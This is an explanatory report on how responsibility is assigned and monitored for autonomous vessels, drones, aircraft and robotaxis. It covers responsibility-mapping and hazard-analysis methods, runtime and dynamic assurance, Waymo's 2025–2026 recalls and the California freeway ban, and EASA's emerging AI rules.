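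Simulation can help with rare events that somebody has thought of. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues note that estimating the probability of a rare event takes a great many simulated runs, though statistical techniques can reduce the number. One is to simulate the rare situation directly. If a corrected vessel avoided 1,000 simulated unlit boats without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 3 in 1,000 for such boats. Because only 1 encounter in 10,000 involves one, they would add at most about 3 failures in 10 million encounters:

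3 × 10⁻³ (failures per unlit boat) × 10⁻⁴ (unlit boats per encounter) = 3 × 10⁻⁷

This holds only if the simulated boats are realistic and 1 in 10,000 is the right frequency. It also leaves out any hazard that nobody put in the simulator.

A basic competence test is still worth having, because it can keep out vessels that fail in ordinary traffic. Henry Liu, who has proposed a driver's test for self-driving cars, told Fortune (2024) that companies confident enough to deploy their cars widely should find the test easy. He also acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash.

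### One gap or two new boundaries?

A third approver would fill the vacant role, but it could be unclear where its responsibility ends and that of each of the other two authorities begins. Suppose salt builds up on the cargo vessel's camera lens. The equipment authority certified the camera, and the new approver tested the network with a clean lens. The training authority prepared the shore crew to supervise the vessel, but the crew can't reach the lens to wipe it. Each of the three could reasonably think one of the others was responsible.

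Handing control to a human supervisor raises a similar problem between approval and operations. The new approver might assume that a supervisor will respond within 30 seconds, while the training authority has prepared each supervisor to watch six vessels at once. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds went wrong in much the same way. An extra certificate would not have corrected it unless the person signing had checked the assumption with the airlines.

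Spayne and colleagues partly deal with this by including the platform and its people among their layers. The extra boundaries should do little harm if the new approver can demand evidence from both authorities and refuse approval when that evidence doesn't fit together. An approver who could examine only the network and its data would probably make things worse, because the other two authorities might stop asking about the vessel's decisions.

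A separate approver therefore makes most sense where different bodies already handle equipment and training, as in UK defence. In commercial shipping, national authorities already certify both ships and seafarers. They could have engineers, data scientists and mariners assess an autonomous vessel together, without creating a new category of approval. They could then make one named official responsible for the result.

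## How can unassigned responsibilities be found before an accident?

Before one official can sign for a whole autonomous system, somebody has to list the duties the signature covers. Accident investigators make such lists only after something has gone wrong. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method engineers can use during design. It builds on the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", from Porter and colleagues' scheme of four senses of responsibility.

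### Drawing the duties

In the formula, an actor is a person, an institution or an AI-based system. An occurrence is something the actor does, decides or fails to do. The analysts draw each occurrence as a box and connect it to an actor with an arrow. They label the arrow with the sense of responsibility, such as a task or a legal duty. An asterisk marks anything that an AI does, because a machine can have a task but can't be liable or to blame.

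The drawing also includes resources, which are things that one task produces and another uses, such as a dataset, a piece of software or a warning. In the paper's simplest example, a car's software has the task of watching for pedestrians and producing a collision warning, and the safety driver has the task of responding. An organisation chart would show only that each task has a holder, while the drawing also shows that the driver depends on the warning. If the warning is late, the driver will probably be late too.

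To build the drawing, a team of specialists lists the people, organisations and AI systems that take part in the operation, along with the resources they use. It then works backwards to the developers, data collectors and others who produced those resources. Finally, it considers seven ways each task could go wrong. Ryan and colleagues adapted these seven ways from earlier work on responsibility and from HAZOP, a structured brainstorming technique that dates from the 1960s.

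| Prompt | Problem |
|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody does the task |
| Misassigned | The wrong person has it, perhaps someone without the training |
| Overloaded | The holder has too much to do |
| Duplicated or conflicting | Two parties do the same task or get in each other's way |
| Insufficient | The holder does only part of the task |
| Early, late or out of order | The task happens at the wrong time |
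| Incorrect | The holder does the task wrongly |

The team finds transferred risk, which no prompt covers, by following the arrows and noting who has to make up for each weakness. If it is usually the same person, that person is carrying risks that others created.

### The Tempe crash as a drawing

Ryan and colleagues first tried the method on the Uber crash in Tempe. They judged that seven of their eight findings about the crash had contributed to the collision. Four of the seven were failings by Uber, such as its poor risk analysis and weak safety culture. They knew of no specific legal duty covering any of the four. No court tested Uber's liability, partly because the company settled with the victim's family.

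The drawing shows how Uber's shortcomings reached the supervisor. Poor risk analysis weakened the automated driving system, which then gave her a late warning.

The paper treats Uber as morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for the poor risk analysis, because pressure to deliver might mean that the poor analysis was not voluntary. This seems generous to Uber. Pressure may excuse an individual engineer, but much of it presumably came from the company. The drawing can't settle the question because it shows Uber as a single actor, and public reports didn't identify the people involved.

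The analysts also knew what had gone wrong when they made the Tempe drawing. It presents the investigators' findings clearly, but it isn't evidence that the method would have found them before the crash.

### A prediction tool for diabetes

The second case is a better test because no accident had happened. Ryan and colleagues were themselves developing an AI tool for doctors who treat type 2 diabetes. It predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. The doctor also sees the factors that most influenced the prediction, such as body mass index, and can ignore the tool.

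Nobody in the first drawing was responsible for established good practice in developing this sort of medical AI, because official guidance was still in draft. The prompts then led the team to consider the software tools used to build the predictor. Many suppliers had written these tools, often for purposes unrelated to safety, and the source code might not be available, so a bug could affect predictions without anyone noticing. The team added tasks for assessing the tools and for checking the training data, which unknown staff at many clinics had entered over the years.

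The analysis also found that individually sensible remedies could together overload the doctor and lengthen consultations. If the tool gives a wrong or inconsistent prediction, the doctor is supposed to look at the explanation, talk to the patient and rely on clinical expertise. Somebody also has to follow the patient's progress to see how well the tool performs.

The explanation may not help much either. Some factors could influence the prediction about equally whether the risk is high or low, so the doctor might be checking one doubtful output against another. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the tool could increase the doctor's burden of risk instead of reducing it. A hospital would want to know this before buying the tool. The paper identifies the overload but doesn't propose longer appointments or any other way to relieve it.

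### When does a duty lead to liability or blame?

A diagram of duties can't by itself show who should pay or be blamed after an accident. Porter and colleagues use an imaginary collision at sea to explain what other conditions must be met.

A supervisor ashore is steering a crewless cargo ship by remote control and sees that it will hit another vessel. The radio link fails before the supervisor can act, and the ship switches to autonomous mode. It is raining heavily, and poor maintenance has left salt on the camera lenses. The ship's trained network can't identify the other vessel in time. The crew of that vessel expect the ship to follow the navigation rules and realise too late that it won't, and several of them die in the collision.

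In a typical negligence claim, the lawyer must show that a party owed the victims a duty of care and breached it. The breach must also have caused the deaths, and they must be within the scope of the duty. Moral blame also requires a practical choice and the ability to foresee the consequences. These conditions give different results for different parties:

| Party | Duty or task | Liability | Blame |
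|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Steer clear of other vessels | Hard to show a breach while the link was down | Not for the lost signal, but perhaps for failing to warn the other crew |
| Ship's owner | Maintain the cameras | Likely if neglect helped cause the collision | Likely, because salt is foreseeable and removable |
| Manufacturer | Install and test the collision-avoidance system | Possible for negligence or a defective product | Depends on whether it could have foreseen so serious a failure |
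| Communications provider | Maintain the link | Possible if its service was inadequate | Depends on whether it could have prevented the outage |
| The ship's AI | Identify other vessels | None | None |

Porter and colleagues expect the families' lawyer to be tempted to focus on the cameras, because dirty lenses are much easier to explain to a court than a neural network's mistake. In their scenario, a claim against the manufacturer succeeds. Liability can therefore depend on what a lawyer can prove, and the party that pays may not be the one best placed to prevent the accident.

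The fault required for criminal liability also varies by offence. A manslaughter charge would require a gross breach of duty. But under British shipping regulations, the owner could be guilty of an offence because the ship broke the collision rules, unless the owner had taken all reasonable precautions.

The conditions for blame can also help find unassigned responsibilities before an accident. If a supervisor could not fairly be blamed for failing to steer a ship when the link to it is down, someone else must be responsible for steering it during that time. In this design, that is in effect the manufacturer, because its software takes over, and the manufacturer should know this.

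### What do other methods catch?

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, starts from commands instead of duties. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe four steps:

1. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as an injury.
2. They draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a person or machine gives commands and receives feedback.
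3. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out or to give it at the wrong time.
4. They work out how each of these situations could arise.

STPA can find accidents in which every part works as intended, but it doesn't estimate probabilities. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies it together with a prompt-based method to a two-armed robot that holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold the patients themselves because of the radiation.

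The team found that a radiographer might approve a posture before the patient was steady, or a patient might move before the robot's arms had returned to a safe position. Even if both people had clear duties, a difference of a few seconds in timing could injure the patient. The team therefore required the robot to wait for the patient to settle after each change of posture. It also added requirements to clarify who was in control, so the method can expose some unclear responsibilities too.

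STPA is less likely to find a problem outside the boundary the analysts draw. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* (Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein, 2022) points to an earlier STPA study of two driverless city ferries. That study left out the control centre ashore, although several of its safety measures relied on one, and it didn't address who was responsible for the passengers' safety.

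Hoem and colleagues adapted a method that the oil industry uses for control rooms. Twelve people, including engineers, designers and mariners, spent two hours online discussing a scenario in which a log blocks the path of a small autonomous ferry. The ferry stops, holds its position and signals a supervisor ashore for help. The group considered what the supervisor would see at each step and what could go wrong.

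An analysis of a passenger ferry found that its operating plan didn't define the supervisor's responsibilities or when to intervene. Nobody had planned how to collect the passengers if the ferry dropped anchor and couldn't continue. The request for help appeared in a corner of the screen, where it was easy to miss. The ferry's previous risk analysis had not identified these problems.

The comparison is a little unfair to STPA, which could have included the control centre. The ferry's plan also assumed a safety operator on board, so it's not surprising that the job ashore was undefined. Such ferries had no supervisors yet, so the group had to rely on people with similar experience. Still, this is a lot of problems to find in two hours.

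A human-centred approach can also cover more than the control room. Preston and colleagues describe how the Welsh ambulance project used observations and interviews to study the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings its AI would become part of. They warn that a developer may call a product human-centred merely because it helps people or predicts their behaviour. One project used the label for a system that predicted how drivers would take over control of a car. Preston and colleagues want to turn these ideas into a full assurance framework, but in 2025 they were still working out what it should require.

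The methods mostly find different things:

| Method | Most likely to catch | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility drawing | Tasks without holders, and risks passed to someone else | Dangerous timing between people who each have a clear task |
| STPA | Commands that are unsafe in a particular situation | Organisations outside the chosen boundary |
| Human-centred study | Jobs and procedures that won't work in practice | Faults in data or models that the participants never see |

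### A delivery drone

An invented service that delivers medicine to suburban gardens by drone shows how to use these methods together. At each address, the drone hovers while a trained landing-site detector checks camera images of the ground. If the detector is confident that the ground is clear, the drone lands. If it isn't, the drone sends the decision to a supervisor in a control room. Hovering drains the battery, so if the supervisor doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the drone follows the detector's best guess.

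The developer trained the detector on labelled garden photographs from a data supplier. The operator runs the service, and each of its supervisors watches ten drones. The regulator has approved flights over residential areas in dry weather.

*Physical AI* (2026) gives general duties that could start the list. Developers should document what a model can do and where it is limited, for example, and operators should maintain safeguards and procedures for intervention. The team would have to make these duties much more specific and then ask whether each holder has the authority, information and time to carry them out:

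| Duty | Holder | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define a safe landing site | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label the photographs correctly | Data supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check that the photographs match the planned flights | Nobody | None assigned | Split between companies | Enough before launch |
| Measure how often the detector accepts a dangerous site | Developer | Yes | Only for photographed conditions | Yes |
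| Approve the drone and its limits | Regulator | Yes | Mostly from the developer | Yes |
| Keep flights within the limits | Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decide when the detector is unsure | Supervisor | Yes | Camera view | Not always |
| Suspend flights after a dangerous landing | Operator | Yes | If somebody reports it | Yes |

The first unassigned responsibility is checking that the photographs match the conditions in which the drone will fly. The supplier took them all on summer days, but the operator wants to fly on December evenings, when it is dark and some residents have hung cables of lights across their gardens. A drone that hits a cable could fall on someone. The supplier has not told the developer when it took the photographs, nor has the operator told the developer when it will fly. The regulator's limits would still allow these flights.

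The developer is best placed to hold this duty, because it can retrain the detector or restrict its use. Its contract should require the supplier to record the date, time and place of every photograph. The operator should have to say where, in which months and at what hours it wants to fly. The developer can then compare these plans with the supplier's records and list the conditions that the photographs cover, and the regulator can make that list binding on the operator. The operator would have to wait for more photographs before flying on December evenings. The engineer who signs the list shouldn't report to the sales department, since the operator is the developer's customer.

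The second gap is harder to see because the duty already has a holder. Each drone lands three times an hour, and the detector is unsure at one landing in ten, so a supervisor receives about three requests an hour. That sounds easy. But suppose each answer takes 20 seconds. If a second drone asks for help less than 10 seconds after the first, the supervisor will finish with it too late. If requests arrive at random, the chance of this is:

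1 − e^(−3 × 10 ÷ 3,600) ≈ 0.8%

About 1 request in 120 would therefore get a late answer, so each supervisor would answer one late every 40 hours. An operator with 20 supervisors on duty would have one late answer every two hours. If snow left the detector's result uncertain at every landing, each supervisor would get 30 requests an hour and answer two or three late.

Even 20 seconds may be optimistic. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest checking whether an AI's output is stable and whether a person can understand it in time. Their example is an air traffic controller who receives a recommended landing order that keeps changing. Similarly, the output of the drone's detector might keep changing as a dog runs around the garden.

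Changing what the drone does when nobody answers is safer than hiring more supervisors. The developer should make it climb and fly home with the medicine. A late answer then means a missed delivery, and the patient may still need the medicine urgently. The repair also creates a new duty, because every drone must now carry enough charge to hover and return fully loaded. The operator can check this before take-off. The team should review the table again after every repair to look for such new duties.

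Listing the duties is enough to expose the first gap. STPA would find the second more directly, because analysts would ask what happens if the command not to land comes too late. A trial with real supervisors would replace the guess of 20 seconds with a measurement.

Neither repair helps if the detector assigns high confidence to a wrong result, because the drone then doesn't request human review. The supervisor can't be responsible for that error while watching nine other drones, so it has to remain the developer's responsibility. The developer could reduce the risk by adding a separate sensor that stops the descent if anything is in the way.

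### How much should anyone rely on these methods?

There is little evidence that any of these methods prevents accidents involving trained components. Ryan and colleagues say that experts and peer reviewers have examined their method and that it uncovered some missing tasks. They could check their diabetes diagram against a real incident only if one occurred. A more practical test would be to give two teams the same system and see whether they find the same gaps.

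There is also little evidence about use in industry. Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning for their views on STPA and an older method that lists possible failures. Their answers suggested that both methods could add useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The study recorded first impressions and didn't measure whether either method made any product safer.

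The results also depend heavily on the analysts. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* warns that one prompt-based method relies strongly on expert judgement and can mislead if the underlying diagram is incomplete. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA study of a radiotherapy system, covered only one hospital department and left out the vendors, the wider hospital and the regulators. It prioritised dangers partly by what interested that department. Trained components make the analysts' job harder because, according to *RL-STPA* (2026), STPA's steps fit engineered parts clearly but need reinterpretation for a learned control policy.

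A completed chart can also be falsely reassuring. Many organisations use a RACI chart, which marks each party as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes how to fill one in for different scenarios. In the drone example, such a chart could correctly mark the supervisor as responsible for every uncertain landing but not show that the supervisor sometimes has no time to answer.

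Companies may also have mixed motives for drawing these charts. Ryan and colleagues suggest their analysis could help show due diligence after an accident. That is a fair reason to keep records, but a company that mainly wants a legal defence has less reason to look for duties its staff can't carry out.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that engineers can't place requirements on a human as they can on a component, but that a display can enforce some of the behaviour they expect. For example, it could disable the button for aborting a landing when the aircraft isn't landing. But a display can't give a supervisor more time. The drone operator could test whether a supervisor has enough time for the responsibilities in the chart by sending the supervisor three practice requests at once on an ordinary afternoon.

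## Who must act when a system's performance changes in service?

A practice test on an ordinary afternoon shows only how a system and its staff performed that afternoon, and a regulator's approval is limited in the same way. Suppose the regulator approves the delivery drones in March. By December the gardens look different, the developer has retrained the landing-site detector twice, and the operator has shortened the hover to fit in more deliveries. The evidence from March no longer describes the current service.

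A different party would notice each change first. The operator's flight records might show that the detector's confidence is low more often. Only the developer knows what it changed in the detector. The operator's managers know about the shorter hover, but they have a reason to favor it.

The shorter hover is an example of practical drift, a gradual loss of safety margin through small compromises in daily work. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) compares it to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when everyone is over the limit. Nobody is trying to undermine safety, and each uneventful week makes the compromise look more reasonable. Practical drift comes from inside the organisation, and it can occur at the same time as the drift that makes a model less accurate, which usually comes from changes in the world around the model.

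### Runtime assurance

Some changes matter within seconds, such as a patch of fog on the runway. Runtime assurance deals with these by surrounding the learned component with simpler parts that watch it and take over if necessary. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, describe the general arrangement. On the runway system, it might work like this:

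1. The learned component estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and the autopilot steers by that estimate.
2. A monitor with its own trusted inputs checks the images, the estimates or both.
3. A switching rule disconnects the network when a measurement passes a threshold, for instance when GPS puts the aircraft more than 4 metres from the centreline.
4. A verified fallback, such as a conventional program that brings the aircraft to a stop, takes over.

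The threshold depends on how quickly the fallback works. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, use a similar taxiing system that must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. If the aircraft is moving sideways at half a metre per second, and the monitor and fallback together need two seconds, the switch has to happen at:

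5 m − (0.5 m/s × 2 s) = 4 m

If the fallback became slower and they needed four seconds, the threshold would have to fall to 3 metres. Whoever changes the fallback therefore has to tell whoever sets the threshold.

Sharifi and colleagues designed a monitor that forecasts how far the aircraft will be from the centreline over the next few moments and acts on the pessimistic end of the forecast. It worked well in simulations of an aircraft and a car. It also needs no access to the inside of the learned component, which is useful because the company that assembles a system often buys that component. But the forecasters were neural networks too, and under the arrangement Fenn and colleagues describe, engineers must be able to trust the monitor more than the component it watches.

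If the monitor and fallback meet design assurance level A, current aviation practice could allow the component to meet only level C. This allowance is attractive because the draft standard for machine learning stops at level C. Fenn and colleagues say there is compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation, but they doubt that a neural network can meet the conditions for the allowance. The network would still have to reach level C, and the monitor would have to catch all the network's failures, including unexpected ones, in all operating conditions.

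### What does a false alarm cost?

A more sensitive monitor catches more errors but also interrupts the component more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose an airline makes 200,000 landings a year and the runway network makes a dangerous error in 1 in 10,000 of them, or 20 a year. The fallback isn't perfect either, and causes a dangerous situation once in 1,000 uses. Two possible settings of the monitor might compare as follows:

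| Per year | Original setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors missed | 1 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 200 | 2,000 |
| Dangerous situations caused by the fallback | 0.2 | 2 |
| Total dangerous events | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The more sensitive setting halves the missed errors but doubles the overall danger. If each false alarm stops an aircraft on the runway for ten minutes, the airline loses about 33 hours of runway time a year at the original setting and 333 hours at the more sensitive one. Even at the original setting, crews would get about ten false alarms for every real one, which would do little to help them stay alert.

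The operator bears the burden of most false alarms, so it will want a looser threshold, but a developer worried about being sued may want a tighter one.

The developer should own the threshold, because only the developer can work out how it affects the safety case. Before the operator accepts the system, the developer should have to tell it how many false alarms to expect, and the developer should need the certifier's agreement to loosen the threshold later. The developer should also design and verify the fallback, while the operator keeps it in working order. The operator is responsible for responding to alarms, which includes dealing with the stopped aircraft and recording what happened. A named person should have the authority to suspend the service if alarms become more frequent.

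### Dynamic assurance

Runtime assurance can keep a single landing safe without anybody noticing that landings in general are getting riskier. Denney and Pai's dynamic assurance covers the longer period by attaching measurements from service to particular claims in the safety case, so that people can see when a claim has stopped being true.

Each measurement becomes a safety indicator with a quantity to count, a threshold, and a period or number of operations over which to count it. Accidents are too rare to be useful indicators by themselves, so Denney and Pai also count failures of the barriers meant to prevent them. In their invented example, an aircraft uses a neural network to help it taxi on a wet runway at dusk. One barrier disconnects the network when its estimates become too poor, for example because something has hidden the centreline.

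In 32 tests before approval, the barrier works 24 times, so its estimated success rate is 0.75. (Other barriers make up for this poor performance.) After approval, the operator lets the network stay connected for longer, so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. In the next ten taxi operations, the barrier fails four times by the original definition. Combining the test results with the results from service gives a new estimate:

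(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 0.714

This is a simple form of Bayesian updating, in which new evidence adjusts an earlier estimate. The four failures also mean that the centreline was hidden at least four times, which raises the estimated chance of that from 5% to 6.7%. Feeding both estimates through the model of the whole system raises the probability of running off the side of the runway from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000. Denney and Pai express the change as a risk ratio:

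risk ratio = current probability ÷ approved probability = 2.39 ÷ 1.60 ≈ 1.49

The risk is about 49% higher than the regulator approved, but still in the same broad category, "low". When the operator then also delays emergency braking, the probability of an accident rises to 24 in 100,000, about 15 times the approved level, and no longer meets the safety target. The operator might easily miss this, because it would still have about a 79% chance (e^(−0.24)) of completing the next 1,000 such operations without an accident.

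The operator must keep counting failures by the original definition. If it redefined failure to match its new practice, most of the evidence of drift would disappear.

This method is less reliable when there are few operations to count. Denney and Pai's indicator allows at most two barrier failures in ten operations. But a barrier that still worked 75% of the time, as it did in the tests, would exceed that limit by chance about 47% of the time, and would fail four or more times 22% of the time. Forty failures in 100 operations would be much stronger evidence that the barrier had got worse, because an unchanged barrier would do that badly less than 0.1% of the time. But waiting for 100 operations means accepting the risk in the meantime, so somebody has to decide in advance how long to wait.

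Denney and Pai focus on the measurement and leave the organisations' roles for later work. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reports interviews with six specialists in aerospace and AI, who emphasised that nobody oversees these systems adequately once they are in use. One suggested a continuing "assurance auditor". A simpler solution would be to specify the required response in the approval. For example, at a risk ratio of 1.5, the developer might have a month to explain the increase. At 5, the operator would have to stop using the system in the affected conditions, and the certifier would reopen the approval.

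### Which updates need approval?

Updates can create hazards as well as remove them. The robotaxi company Waymo had to recall its software because cars were passing stopped school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, its notice to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the affected software as releases from 20 August 2025 until the 5 November release. Waymo's monitoring found a case on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

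The correction may not have worked either. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began examining the correction on 6 November 2026. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the new software.

A developer should therefore not decide alone whether an update is safe just because it is meant to be an improvement. A better test is whether any claim in the safety case needs new evidence:

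| Change | Who should agree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More detailed fault records, with no effect on behaviour | Developer | Every claim still has its evidence |
| Different alarms, or more frequent ones | Developer and operator | Supervisors need training and time to respond |
| A retrained network, with the same limits | Certifier as well | The old test results came from different weights |
| A looser threshold, a new fallback or a wider operational design domain | Certifier as well | The approval assumed the old one |

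Emergency restrictions should be an exception. Either the developer or the operator should be able to ban flights in fog immediately and do the paperwork afterwards. Lifting the ban should take longer, because it requires evidence that the problem has gone.

Requiring approval for every retrained network could delay urgent corrections, and it would be impossible for a system that learns continuously. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes the FAA's roadmap for continuous learning, under which regulators would assess the mechanism that changes the model instead of every version it produces. That would save a lot of work, but a sound mechanism can still produce a bad version, so the operator would need good indicators of performance and a way to restore the previous version.

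California's treatment of Waymo shows how much the type of change can matter. In January 2026, Waymo asked the state to approve a new passenger safety plan (*Advice Letter Summary Form*, 2026). It needed the plan for a new vehicle and a larger operating area, both of which the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already approved. The California Public Utilities Commission approved the plan in August, more than six months later (CPUC, 2026). In June, while the request was pending, Waymo changed how its cars behave around freeway construction and installed the new software across the fleet in two weeks.

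### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo designs its driving system, owns its cars and runs the taxi service. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how it dealt with cars that drove into freeway construction zones that spring. In April, six cars in Phoenix passed signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing the cases on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its response to closures.

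On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June another internal group, the Safety Board, decided to recall the driving system in all 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo started installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June.

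The problem came back in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a car drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic. None of the closed-lane incidents led to a collision or injury.

On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, a practice it considered "an imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. The order applied only to California, but Waymo also stopped using freeways elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company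 had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo then filed two recalls, which according to Rivers covered 4,488 vehicles each. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had fixed before filing. The other was for the closed lanes, and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

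Waymo's committee took the cars off the freeways in May, almost three weeks before the Safety Board decided on a recall, and the DMV's order came before the November recalls. The recall process therefore did not take the cars off the freeways in either season. The recalls were still useful because they put the dates and the number of incidents on the public record, which shows that the June software had not ended the problem.

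It is harder to tell whether the June software helped, because the incident counts leave out the closures that cars handled correctly. The error rate could have fallen even as incidents continued. There is also no clear sign of practical drift. Waymo's account of the spring incidents describes software that misjudged construction zones, not staff who gradually relaxed a rule.

Waymo's response did change, though. After seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, the committee restricted freeway driving within a day. In the autumn, the cars kept using freeways while eight incidents accumulated over five weeks. Incidents that are spread out may each look like an isolated mistake, and a safety indicator is supposed to make the pattern visible. If Waymo had committed to leaving the freeways after two closed-lane incidents in a month, it would have left before the three on 9 November.

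### When the developer is also the operator

Waymo could respond quickly in the spring because it was both developer and operator. The people who could restrict the service worked for the same company as the people who could change the software, so they could share monitoring data without a contract between companies. Waymo also owned all the cars, so it had no other owners to notify. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to send instructions to airlines around the world, and an airworthiness directive has to reach every one of them.

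A combined company also pays for both false alarms and accidents, which should encourage it to choose a sensible threshold. But accidents also harm people outside the company. Construction workers take much of the risk when a car drives into a closed lane, and they have no say in how the software balances that risk against other hazards or a passenger's delay.

A company that both develops and operates a system also loses an outside check. An airline can refuse an update that gives its pilots too many alarms, or complain that a correction hasn't worked. At Waymo, employees raise such objections with their own colleagues. That can work if the people responsible for safety can stop a profitable service without asking those responsible for revenue. Uber was also both developer and operator when it removed safeguards from its test cars.

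A regulator therefore has more to do when one company has both roles. It needs regular incident data from the company, including how often the system encountered the hazard and handled it correctly. It also needs to decide what counts as a successful correction before the company offers one. Suppose Waymo's cars had been entering 1 in 1,000 of the freeway closures they encountered. To show with 95% confidence that new software had reduced the rate, the company would need about 3,000 encounters in a row in which no car entered a closure. It could collect many of these in simulation or with a safety driver in the car, and the DMV could check the results before letting driverless cars back on the freeways.

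## How are aviation regulators reassigning responsibility?

When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, California's DMV had only one company to deal with. Aviation regulators usually deal with several, because different organisations design an aircraft, fly it and supply it with data. If software takes over a pilot's decisions, the regulator has to decide which of these organisations takes on the pilot's duties.

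Neither European nor American regulators have finished reassigning responsibility. European regulators started with the technology and are working out what evidence to require for each kind of AI. In the United States, regulators started with one type of operation, long-distance drone flights, and want the company that runs the flights to take on most of the pilot's duties.

### Europe's four levels of AI

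The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it shares work with the "human end user", such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels. The examples below are invented:

| Level | EASA's name | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | People, who don't deal directly with the AI | Software that tidies flight data for later analysis |
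| 1 | Augmentation and assistance | A person, with the AI's help | A display that suggests airports for an emergency landing |
| 2 | Cooperation or collaboration | The AI, under human oversight | A system that changes course while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Advanced automation | The AI, with little or no human intervention at the time | A cargo drone that avoids other traffic by itself |

One system that seems to fit level 1 was a finalist in a competition EASA held in September. It helps crews compare options and notice what they are unsure about. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says "the pilot remains the decision-maker" (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

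A higher level doesn't necessarily mean more danger. Bad advice from an AI during an engine fire could kill everyone on board, while a fully automatic system might control only the cabin lights. EASA therefore wants the amount of checking to depend on both the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the AI. For AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work, it suggests that a tool needs its own qualification if people rely on its output without checking it, but may not need one if somebody fully and independently verifies that output.

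### What does the first European proposal ask for?

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's summary, the proposal responds to the EU AI Act and should eventually allow the use of AI in other areas of aviation. It contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems at levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology.

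EASA's conference paper explains what these themes mean in practice. AI assurance includes showing that the system works safely within its declared operational domain, controlling how people select and label the data, testing the system's robustness, and connecting the results to the aircraft's safety assessment. Much of this work would naturally fall to the developer. Users and authorities also need to know the system's limits and the assumptions behind it.

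The organisation that uses the system would have more to do under human factors. It needs to give its staff a realistic role, suitable training, and a way to override the system and recover from its mistakes. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. Somebody also has to watch for drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service.

Many of these jobs need both the developer and the airline. A developer can provide an override button, but only the airline can make sure its pilots have practised using it. The airline can watch for drift only if the developer has told it what normal performance looks like. General standards for trustworthy AI may require both jobs without specifying who does each one.

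EASA plans another proposal that will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation, which seems the natural place to assign these jobs. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date. But as of 10 September 2026 the proposal had not appeared, according to Ryan, and EASA had not responded to the comments on NPA 2025-07, whose comment period closed in March.

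### What if nobody is there?

A separate document, the proposed Issue 3 of EASA's AI concept paper, covers Level 3. EASA published it on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It is guidance rather than law. It also extends EASA's earlier work to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

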